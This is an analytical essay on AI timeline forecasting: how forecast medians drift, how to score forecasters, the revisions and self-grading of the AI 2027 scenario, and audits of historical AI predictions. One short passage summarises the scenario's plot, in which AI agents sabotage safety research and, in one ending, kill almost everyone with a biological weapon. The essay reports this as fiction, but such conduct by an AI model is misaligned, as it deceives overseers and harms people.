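In January 2026, A's median is January 2029. If nothing has arrived by then, A's median becomes January 2032, and if nothing has arrived by that date either, it becomes January 2035. A's beliefs haven't changed, though it looks as if A is changing the forecast to avoid being wrong. A assumes a constant yearly chance of arrival, so the time already spent waiting has no effect on the time still to wait, and the median is always three years away.

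The median of any other forecast also moves later when the milestone doesn't arrive, though not at the same speed. A forecaster who has waited until year t must discard the probability they put on earlier years and find the point that splits the rest in half. If S(t) is the probability they originally put on the milestone arriving after year t, the new median m solves S(m) = S(t)/2. S(t) falls as the years go by, so m moves later. In the invented forecast with a median of 2033 and a mode of 2029, 27% of the probability has gone if 2029 ends without the milestone. The new median is then the 63.5% point of the original forecast, which falls in 2036 at the earliest.

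For some reasonable forecasters, the median date for AGI moves later by more than a year with each year that passes. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which the yearly chance of AGI is constant but unknown. Each year without AGI is a reason to lower the estimate of that chance, though by less if the forecaster was surer of it at the start. In Epoch AI's example, a forecaster starts with an estimate of 1 in 100 and sees a hundred years without AGI. The estimate falls to 1 in 200 if they held it loosely, but only to 1 in 110 if they held it firmly.

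For a forecaster who starts with a yearly chance of 1 in 4 and holds the estimate loosely, the same formula gives a median three years away, just like A's. After three years without the event, the yearly chance is 1 in 7 and the median is six years away. After six more, the chance is 1 in 13 and the median is twelve years away. The forecaster has only updated on the event not happening, but to a critic this record looks even worse than A's.

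Davidson's model leaves out a lot, including any evidence about how close AI is to the milestone. Most people who publish AI timelines think they have such evidence, and many of them expect the yearly chance to rise as AI improves. In that case, their median should move less than a year later for each year that passes, and each year without the milestone counts against them more than the last. News can also move a median earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, moved his from 2029 to 2027 during 2022, according to AI Futures Project, although the passing of time alone would have pushed it later. Forecasters in different decades have often put AI 15 to 25 years away. A low and steady yearly chance would explain this, but so would forecasters having no idea and choosing a comfortable distance.

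The probability a forecaster gives to a fixed event, such as "AGI by the end of 2030", must equal the average probability they expect to give it later. A forecaster who expects that probability to be higher on average next month should raise it now. Their median arrival date doesn't have to follow this rule.

But the rule is about averages, so a probability can still fall most of the time. A's probability that the milestone arrives by the original three-year mark starts at 50%. If the milestone doesn't arrive, that probability drops to 37% after one year, 21% after two and zero after three. This fall is consistent with the rule because there was also a 20.6% chance that the milestone would arrive in the first year and raise the probability to 100%. The two possible outcomes for the first year average out to the original 50% (0.206 × 100% + 0.794 × 37%).

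Forecasters should avoid drift that the rule can't explain, which a judge can detect only across many forecasts. Nordhaus and Durlauf, in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, show that successive revisions to a forecast of the same event should fluctuate randomly if the forecaster is rational. Real forecasters often fail this test. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, examined predictions about the economy, energy use and oil prices, and found in 50 of 51 tests that revisions tended to be followed by others in the same direction. This suggests the forecasters took in news too slowly. An AI forecaster whose probabilities for many different fixed dates all kept rising in small steps, year after year, would deserve the same suspicion.

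### Why early forecasters look worse at first

Even if A's probabilities are exactly correct, there is a 50% chance that nothing arrives within three years and that a reader who checks then finds A trailing B by 1.8 to 1. If B's probabilities are exactly correct, there is only a 10% chance that an arrival within three years makes B look wrong.

B also loses little while the milestone fails to arrive. Compared with someone who says it never will, B loses only a factor of 1.1 after three years and a factor of two after twenty. In this example, B can fall behind A only if the milestone arrives. Until then, people who gave late dates will look more prudent than people whose early dates have passed, regardless of who understood the technology better.

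With real forecasts, we can observe progress towards AGI as well as its arrival, and that progress can discredit a late date too. Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report, a prominent forecast from the early 2020s, centred AGI on the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, praises much of the report but concludes that this date no longer seems plausible, even though AGI hadn't arrived. That conclusion rests on a judgement of how much recent progress means, whereas we can test an early date just by waiting for it to pass. Defenders of 2055 can reply that the last steps will be the hardest, and nobody can yet prove them wrong.

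Even arrival would settle the matter less than people expect, because it will happen only once. If it came at year three, a reader who started out undecided would give A 79%. That is a sensible level of confidence after one event, but about one in five such bets on A would be wrong. Taggart and colleagues could rank their invented forecasters reliably because they had thousands of broken products to examine. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting, and propose comparing influential models' predictions with outcomes as evidence accumulates.

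Several people missing together doesn't solve this problem. If ten forecasters gave the same early date because they all relied on the same trend line, their misses are one piece of evidence that the trend line misled them. Counting them as ten separate failures would turn 1.8 to 1 into more than 300 to 1.

### When repeated misses become damning

A ratio of 19 to 1 is a useful threshold for losing trust in a forecaster, though no threshold is fixed. At that ratio, a reader who began undecided is 95% confident in B. A reaches it after fifteen quiet years, or five missed medians in a row.

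Overconfident forecasters lose credibility much faster. If A had given the milestone a 95% chance of arriving within three years, the chance of a miss would have been 5%, and one miss would have favoured B by 18 to 1. A single failed "almost certainly" should reduce trust about as much as fifteen years of missed 50% forecasts.

Failing to update a forecast also makes the forecaster's record worse. After nine years A still says "three years away" and trails B by 5.9 to 1. A forecaster who began with the same median but was less sure of the yearly chance gave a 25% probability to nine years passing without the event, twice what A gave, and trails B by only 2.9 to 1. A can defend an unchanged forecast only by claiming to have known the yearly chance precisely from the beginning, which is very hard to believe of anyone forecasting a technology that has never existed. So critics should be harder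 on someone who keeps repeating "three years" than on someone whose date has slipped by more.

All of A's misses could also come from one mistake, such as underestimating how hard it is to make AI reliable. Nine years of waiting for the same milestone may therefore be strong evidence about A's view of that milestone but weak evidence about A's judgement in general. Misses on unrelated milestones are better evidence of a forecaster's general judgement. If A gave five unrelated events a 50% chance each, B gave them 10% each, and none happened, the ratio would again be about 19 to 1, and it would be hard to attribute A's misses to a single mistake.

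But the critic also has to count the hits. Each time an event happens that A put at 50% and B at 10%, it favours A by about five to one, which cancels almost three misses. If two of these five events happened, A would be well ahead of B, although a hostile reader could still publish an accurate list of A's three failed predictions.

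## AI 2027: how one scenario was read, graded and revised

Few real forecasters leave a record as tidy as A's and B's, but Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) have come close. In April 2025, they published *AI 2027*, a scenario, with dates, in which AI overtakes people within three years. They have since published their medians, graded their own predictions and moved their dates both later and earlier.

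### The story and the beliefs behind it

The story follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Its AI agents get steadily better at programming during 2025 and 2026 and come close to automating it in early 2027. China steals OpenBrain's best model, which tightens the race between the two countries. AI then takes over AI research, and each generation helps build a more capable one. About a year after automating programming, OpenBrain has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at every cognitive task.

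When staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. If they continue at full speed, the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. If they slow down for a few months, the company switches to safer methods and probably keeps control of the AI, though Lifland told AXRP that nobody could be very confident of that even in this ending.

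Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027 when the group began writing in early 2024. He thought AI was already good at most things except long projects, which require it to notice and correct its own mistakes over many steps. Companies had not yet trained it much for such work, so he thought a few more orders of magnitude of training might be enough.

By publication, Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028. The launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, is subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Co-author Scott Alexander explained there that the group had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year, "and because it would be annoying to change". Other team members had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a one in five chance that AI would advance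 at least that fast.

The group was less cautious on the scenario's front page, where it called the story "our best guess" and wrote "Our goal is predictive accuracy." Someone who read only the title and front page would probably have taken 2027 as the predicted date, although the lead author's median, given in the launch post, was already a year later.

### Eight years of medians

AI Futures Project has published a history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI, by which it means Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

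| When stated | Kokotajlo's AGI median | Lifland's AGI median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | No record |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | No record |
| November 2020 | 2030 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 from December | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
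| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The earliest entries are rough. Lifland inferred the 2070 and 2050 figures from Kokotajlo's estimates of a 30% and then a 40% chance that AI would match people by 2040, and the 2030 figure is for a "point of no return" rather than AGI itself. Even so, the biggest changes clearly came before *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median moved about forty years earlier between 2018 and the end of 2020, and Lifland's moved almost thirty years earlier between 2021 and April 2025. The delays that followed were much smaller, about two and a half years for Kokotajlo and three and a half for Lifland.

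Lifland's record also looks like the slow drift that Nordhaus found among economic forecasters. In 2021 he gave transformative AI a little over a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. In July 2022 he said about 20%, and by mid-2024 his AGI median was 2035, which implies more than 50% by 2036. He says he used to discount short timelines because people who expect AI soon are more likely to work on AI safety. That was a sensible worry about bias, but he seems to have given it too much weight.

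### titotal's critique

Some of the delay in 2025 came from errors in the group's work. It had published a computer model alongside the scenario that extrapolated METR's time horizon to the point where AI could do all of a company's programming. A pseudonymous blogger, titotal, examined the model in detail and argued that it had very little empirical support.

The main dispute was about whether the time horizon would double faster over time. The original model gave a 45% weight to a constant doubling time, 45% to doublings that get faster and 10% to doublings that get slower. To see how much this choice matters, suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then becomes infinite after 40 months (4 ÷ 0.1). If each doubling takes 5% less time, it becomes infinite after 80 months, and if the doubling time stays constant,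 it never does. But the first three doublings take 10.8, 11.4 and 12 months in the three cases, so a forecaster with a year of noisy data could hardly tell the cases apart.

titotal objected that nothing in the data supported the accelerating curve and that the group had picked its formula arbitrarily. Kokotajlo and Lifland agreed that the formula was fairly arbitrary, but they defended the acceleration. Lifland argues that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of any length, so its time horizon must at some point become infinite, which a constant doubling time would never produce. He also thinks that going from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one minute to five. These are reasonable arguments that the trend will bend, but they don't say when, and Lifland admits that his belief hardly depends on past data. In the group's later model he raised the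 weight on acceleration to about 90%.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also conceded that a graph they had shared on social media didn't show a typical run of their model, and that they had called one case "exponential" although it also sped up once AI began to help with research. They withdrew one of their arguments for acceleration and paid titotal $500 for finding the mistakes.

The forecasters first replied that the critique wasn't strong enough to move their overall median significantly. Lifland later edited the reply to say that the resulting changes might well move it significantly. In July 2025 he moved his median AGI forecast from 2031 to 2033, citing the corrections to the model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down.

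One reader complained that the technical details were free parameters tuned to fit the authors' intuitions. Lifland said he had tried to avoid this but had probably done it to some extent, and he agreed that the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast. He also conceded that the group should have said more prominently how much the results depended on judgement. He still thought it worth publishing the least bad model available, partly because others could then criticise it. titotal's critique supports this, since nobody outside the group could have found the errors in a private model.

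### The "delayed" doomsday

Around the start of 2026 the group released a new model, and several news outlets reported that it had delayed the predicted end of humanity. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Inc.'s was "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline". In the scenario, humanity is destroyed in 2030, not 2027, and only in one of the two endings.

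In January 2026 AI Futures Project published a correction that named the articles it disputed. Some journalists had implied that the group was confident about 2027. Several had compared the year in the title, which was a mode (the most likely year), with the new model's result when every input was set to its median. They had also attributed that result to Kokotajlo, but it came from Lifland's inputs, which were the default on the group's website.

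These mistakes kept circulating after the correction. Voss (2026) wrote in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, published on a small AI news site in October, that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. His median had been 2027 until early 2025, but it was 2028 when the scenario came out and December 2030 in January 2026. The 2034 figure is much closer to Lifland's median, so it may come from the website's default display.

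| What is compared, for Kokotajlo | Before | After | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median with median | 2028 | December 2030 | About two and a half years |
| Mode with mode | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 | One or two years |
| The years that Voss gave | 2027 | 2034 | Seven years |

Voss's article was also out of date, because the group had moved its dates earlier twice since January.

The group was partly to blame for the confusion. It admitted that the comparison was "tricky since we didn't report our new mode or old medians very prominently". On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, it had added a note to the scenario's front page explaining that 2027 was its modal year and that its medians were somewhat later. A careful journalist writing in January could have read this note, but the title still gave the group's mode, not its median. Lifland told AXRP that the name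 had helped focus people on the timeline more than the group expected, and that some were annoyed to find that 2027 wasn't its median.

### The group grades itself

The scenario contains enough numbers for anyone to check it well before 2027 ends. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) estimated how fast AI was progressing compared with the scenario. A pace of 1 means AI is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast. For example, the scenario had the leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI didn't reach that value until October. Counting from the scenario's publication in April, OpenAI took six months to reach a value that the scenario predicted would take two or three, so the pace for this prediction was between a third and a half.

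The group's main finding was that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace, and it adjusted the rest of the scenario's timeline to match. In the scenario, AI goes from automated programming to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, or roughly December 2027 to July 2029. The group also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, so it moved the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

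A different way of averaging would have produced a higher grade. The group sorted 15 predictions into categories, scored each category and then combined the scores, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group rejected these figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it considers less central than what AI can do. This is a good reason, and the group is more credible for choosing the lower number and publishing both. But a grader should ideally fix the weights before seeing the results, and the scenario didn't include any weights.

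The group's mistake with the graph also affected its grade. METR's time horizon, counting tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the line the group originally drew on its graph. The 1.04 figure is the better test of whether the model was right, but readers in April 2025 saw the faulty line, so 0.66 is the better test of what the group told the public.

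The other predictions varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

The worst result was probably for the prediction that matters most to the story, how much AI speeds up AI research. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the group's own estimate, this speed-up was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. It argued that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centres, which are weaker evidence of what AI can do in the real world. The group attributed most of the shortfall to having overestimated the speed-up at the start of 2025. One of the authors replied to the blog that revenue had since overtaken the scenario's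 forecast.

The group thought most of its qualitative predictions were on track, though these are harder to grade. It wrote that AI agents had turned out impressive but unreliable, as predicted, and conceded that the race between companies was closer than it had expected. The scenario predicted that companies would update their models "frequently". The group counted this as correct, but a reader who had taken "frequently" to mean daily or weekly retraining gave the prediction a B or B-minus.

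A single pace is also a good summary only if events differ from the scenario just in speed. The group does check whether events are taking a different course altogether, but it makes that judgement itself. The scenario has China pooling its AI companies' efforts under state direction in mid-2026. By August the group had concluded that this probably hadn't happened, and adjusting for speed doesn't make the prediction partly correct.

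### Back towards 2027

In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) gives Lifland's change as early 2032 to mid-2030. These dates are for automated programming, which both men expect before AGI, so they don't belong in the table of AGI medians. Comparing Kokotajlo's January AGI median with his April coder median would make his forecast appear to have moved two and a half years instead of about one and a half.

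In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier again and changed their method. They now wrote that relying on the time horizon had "huge weaknesses", partly because people disagree so much about whether its doublings will speed up. The year before, titotal had made a similar argument.

Their preferred method instead takes the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, subtracts one and assumes the result doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2 times, the doubling time at five months and the speed-up needed for an Automated Coder at 20 times. Going from 1 (2 − 1) to 19 (20 − 1) takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which points to spring 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time closer to three and a half months, which would move the date to late 2027.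 Kokotajlo chose five months partly in deference to colleagues who thought the growth was slower.

In August, the group also raised its grade for the scenario. It put progress at roughly 70–90% of the predicted pace, depending on the measures and the averaging, and used 75% as its working figure. This grade isn't directly comparable with the 65% from February, because the group had dropped some older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had done badly. Some of the improvement may therefore come from that change. Todd found a similar pattern in forecasts by the heads of AI companies. What they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months, which is between a third of the predicted pace and the full pace.

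The November update brought a much larger change. Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was making overall AI progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. Nine months earlier, the scenario's prediction of AI's contribution to research had been among its least accurate. The group's forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and give AGI, which they define demandingly, roughly even odds of arriving before 2028, so their AGI medians are presumably near the end of 2027.

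The group reached 2027 in several ways. In one, they kept only the runs of their model that matched the new estimate, and the median date among these was February 2027. This is risky because such a fast acceleration was very unlikely under the model. The remaining runs are therefore its most extreme ones, and the mismatch may mean that the model itself is wrong. The group also used simpler methods, most of which gave dates in the second half of 2027, though one gave mid-2028.

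Critics doubt both the evidence and the conclusion. Tadepalli, who had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic probably also gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration. For AI to explain nearly all of it, researchers would have to work about seven times as fast, and he calculates that Anthropic would then rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was 40% of headcount, which he thinks implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. The survey understates the full effect because it compared the best AI with an older model rather than with no AI, but 1.3 is still far below seven. He adds that faster AI research wouldn't show that AI will soon beat experts in other fields.

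In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared the scenario with data on work inside AI companies. After adjusting for ambiguous tasks, he found that AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and about nine minutes long at Google. He concluded that the scenario overestimates the length of real tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100.

This isn't a simple miss, because the scenario used METR's scale and, as Naam acknowledges, its authors expected real work to be harder. But the scenario only comes true if AI can do that real work, so a good grade on METR's tasks is weaker support for the group's forecast than it looks. thezvi accepts the move towards earlier dates, but thinks many people were only making an update they should have made months before.

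### Was the title a mistake?

In an online discussion of AI forecasts, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about AI risk, accused the AI 2027 group of "sacrificing credibility come 2027" for short-term attention, at the expense of more cooperative people. Others who warn about AI would presumably share the embarrassment if 2027 passed uneventfully, although they hadn't chosen the title. He also dislikes the habit of exchanging timelines, which he compares to exchanging astrological signs.

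Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and thinks he had some influence on the project, disagreed. He argued that people who believe timelines are this short should say so loudly, so that others treat the problem as urgent and so that they themselves "can stand corrected when it doesn't happen". This is a strong argument for publishing a forecast but a weaker one for the title "AI 2027". In April 2025 the group didn't expect the scenario's events to happen by the end of 2027, so it wouldn't be proved wrong if they didn't.

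Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, thought the group's timelines were too aggressive but that the title would matter little. He argued that people won't mind the wrong year if, by the end of 2027, AI has advanced so far that nobody considers it a normal technology. If it hasn't, "AI 2029" would have looked just as bad. He may be right about how people will eventually judge the scenario, but the newspapers' reaction in January 2026 shows that the year in the title could damage the group's credibility almost two years before 2027 ended.

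Kokotajlo said that the group would probably have changed the title if Yudkowsky had complained before the launch, and Yudkowsky accepted that his silence might have been a mistake. The authors had held a survey to choose the name. Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", after his 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like", and his second was "Crunchtime 2027". In hindsight, he thinks only his third choice, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better than the title they used, though the web address that went with it, superintelligence2027.com, still included the year.

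The title has become riskier since that discussion. Until November 2026, the group could have responded to an uneventful 2027 by pointing to its later median forecasts. All of its forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. If none did, that would count against their forecasts as well as the title, unless governments or companies had deliberately slowed AI down.

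## What audits of earlier AI forecasts found

Few forecasters grade themselves as openly as the AI 2027 group, so most evidence about the accuracy of AI forecasts comes from audits by other people. These audits cover predictions made since the 1950s and reach very different results. Auditors must decide which statements to collect, what each one meant and who should grade it, and these choices can affect the result as much as the forecasts do. A misread spreadsheet produced one of the best-known findings, that experts' predictions about AI are no different from anyone else's.

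### The optimists of the 1960s

People who distrust AI timelines often point out that the field's founders expected human-level AI within a few decades. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), a researcher at Open Philanthropy, checked the original sources to see how common this optimism had been.

Some early AI forecasts were too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would write music with "considerable aesthetic value". A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. His more famous claim, that machines would be capable of any human work within twenty years, is often dated to 1965, but Muehlhauser quotes it from 1960. In the same passage, Simon wrote that people would keep a comparative advantage in some manual work, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser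 therefore doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI.

This reading seems too generous. Comparative advantage determines who does a job when people and machines could both do it. Simon used the word "technologically" to introduce his claim about what machines could do, and "economically" to introduce his claim about jobs. In context, he was fairly cautious about employment, but he was still wrong about the technology.

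Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, is harder to grade. In 1961 he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime, a claim no firmer than Anthropic's "could". In 1967 he wrote that he was "convinced" the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation, which was wrong on any ordinary meaning of "generation".

The most extreme forecast attributed to Minsky probably shouldn't count against him. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Other researchers accused the reporter, Brad Darrach, of inventing quotations, and his article also gave Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald". Minsky later recalled thinking that an intelligent system might take from four to four hundred years.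 The earliest source Muehlhauser could find for this dates from 1981, so Minsky may have been remembering his views as more cautious than they were.

Between 1962 and 1970, the mathematician I. J. Good pushed back his predicted date by 16 years. In 1962 he guessed that machines would be tackling science's hardest problems by 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years.

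But these men weren't typical of their colleagues. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later. Nearly three quarters thus expected to wait more than 20 years, even though the survey came at the end of the period that Muehlhauser considers the peak of the hype. The survey offered no answer choices between 20 and 50 years, so it gives only a rough idea of the median. Most early papers on AI gave no dates at all, and Muehlhauser suspects that researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it.

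Muehlhauser also questions the common belief that every AI boom came with promises of human-level AI. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, commercial programs that reproduced specialists' decisions in narrow fields. Later collectors of AI forecasts found only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. Muehlhauser's study was short and relied on his overall impressions from reading or skimming several histories, so another reader might weigh the same sources differently. But his quotations are long enough for readers to check his interpretations, including his reading of Simon.

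### Ninety-five dates and a misread column

The best-known audit of AI timelines is *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong then reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year by which a forecaster gave AI a 50% chance of arriving, or the median answer when a source reported several experts. If a forecaster dated only partial AI or superintelligence, he used that date.

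Other people could reasonably have assigned different years to the same predictions. AI Impacts, a research group that has re-examined the data, notes that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same thing. Armstrong's method could turn them into dates fifty years apart.

Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters commonly disagreed by fifty years, so most of them must be wrong by decades whenever AI arrives. The forecasts also clustered: 34 of the 95 forecasts (36%) put AI 16 to 25 years away. The popular explanation is that a date in this range is soon enough to make a forecaster's work seem important but too late for them to be proved wrong during their career.

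Audits also found little support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The theory also implies that older forecasters should expect AI sooner, but AI Impacts found almost no correlation between age and predicted waiting time (r = −0.017).

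The most damaging conclusion in Armstrong and Sotala (2012) was that experts' forecasts looked just like non-experts', which suggested that expertise didn't help people predict AI timelines. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explained that the paper had not compared experts with non-experts. The public data had no column for expertise, but it did have one for how each forecaster had reached a date, with "expert authority" as a possible answer. That label applied to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, exactly the numbers of experts and non-experts in the paper.

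As a result, experts who gave reasons for their dates had counted as non-experts, and non-experts who relied on an expert's opinion had counted as experts. Darrach, the *Life* reporter, was in the "expert" group. Kurzweil, Good and at least three others were in both groups, because they had given reasons on some occasions and not on others. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) attributed it to a misunderstanding between the two of them about what the data meant, and noted that Grace had caught it because they had made the data public.

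Armstrong then regrouped the forecasts by the forecaster's field, using an edited version of the data:

| Forecasters | AI 10–25 years away | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups clearly differ, though Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The difference doesn't show that the experts are more accurate. People who work on AGI may expect it soon because they understand the technology, or they may have chosen the work because they already expected AGI soon.

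By 2012, 15 of the predictions had already failed, and their waiting times looked much like those of the full set. Armstrong and Sotala also concluded from this that recent forecasts probably suffered from the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* shows that the comparison doesn't support this conclusion, because short forecasts come due sooner and so are overrepresented among the failures. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 people divided their forecasts equally between ten, twenty and thirty years ahead. If AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2010, all three sets of ten-year forecasts have failed, but only two sets of twenty-year forecasts and one of thirty-year forecasts. Ten-year forecasts then make up half of the failures but only a third of all forecasts, even though people's forecasting habits haven't changed.

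If forecasting habits had stayed the same, the failed predictions should have had shorter waiting times than the full set. The two groups had similar waiting times, which suggests that habits had changed, nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala concluded. All 15 failures also had to be dates that were too early, because that is the only kind of error an audit of AGI dates can find before AGI arrives.

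### Who gets into the sample

AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey summaries, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years and statements that weren't really about general AI. It also added some predictions it knew of. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes the resulting set of 65 forecasts. The six made before 1980 all put AI less than 30 years away, which was the median wait for the whole set. If early forecasters had been no different from later ones, the probability of this would have been only 1.6% (0.5⁶). The pioneers whose public predictions survive seem to have been unusually optimistic, although the 1972 survey reached about ten times as many people and its respondents were more cautious.

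Even in the cleaned data, 46 of the 65 forecasts come from three narrow sources. Muehlhauser counted 5 by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a close-knit circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews by Alexander Kruel in 2011 and 2012. The people who did the search were working for MIRI, and one of MIRI's founders belonged to the futurist circle. People with other contacts might have found quite different forecasts.

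A wider search would still find too many early dates, because people who expect AI soon are more likely to say so in public. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons. Publishers like surprising and worrying claims, such as a prediction of AI in ten years, while someone who expects it in a hundred years may see no reason to bring it up. If ten people write books about the year 2050 and each expects AI in a different decade of the century, probably only those who expect it before 2050 will mention it.

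People who compile forecasts can add to the bias toward early predictions. Mitchell Kapor bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the original data recorded a prediction by Kurzweil but none by Kapor. The data also contained several estimates of 70 years from a group that had apparently been asked whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never. The data counted everyone who chose the first answer as predicting 70 years and omitted everyone else.

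To estimate the size of the effect, AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, who answer anonymously and don't need a striking opinion to take part. The survey medians were later by something on the order of a decade, although only about half of the surveys showed a difference. For example, AI researchers' public statements had a median of 2051, compared with 2062 in Kruel's interviews. (The interviews are in both sets, so even this comparison isn't clean.)

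Surveys of AI experts can't correct for the fact that people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to work on it, however many experts they include. AI Impacts guesses in *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) that this makes experts' medians around two decades earlier. Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), but all of them had chosen careers in AI or a closely related field. However, two decades is a rough estimate from small groups, and optimists may have joined the field because they had noticed something that others had missed.

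These audits are therefore a good reason to be suspicious of a collection of AI dates from newspapers and books, but they are much weaker evidence about whether any particular forecaster is biased. The cluster of predictions at about twenty years ahead is also weak evidence of bias, since a low and steady yearly chance of AI would explain it too.

### Kurzweil, graded by himself and by others

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, is unusually easy to audit because he described the technology of 2009 and 2019 in detail in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he graded 147 predictions for 2009 from his own books. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He often describes this as 86% accuracy, counting the first two groups. For the 108 predictions from the 1999 book, he gave himself 94%.

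Armstrong was dissatisfied with the existing ratings of Kurzweil's predictions, so he organized his own. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong 2013) reports that nine volunteers graded the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book on a five-point scale from "true" to "false". A separate group on Youtopia, a volunteering website, did the same. In 2020, Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 people, who graded the predictions for 2019.

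| Graders | Predictions graded | True, or mostly so | False, or mostly so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 108, for 2009 | 94% | 6% at most |
| Nine volunteers | 172, for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172, for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 105, for 2019 | 24% | 67% |

The first three rows cover the same chapter on 2009. Kurzweil found 108 predictions in it and Armstrong found 172, because Armstrong split the text into smaller statements. For example, he counted "Intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel" and "Local roads, though, are still predominantly conventional" as two predictions. A volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil scored 50% on the pair. A grader who treated them as one prediction could call it false, because there were no intelligent roads, or partly correct, because local roads hadn't changed.

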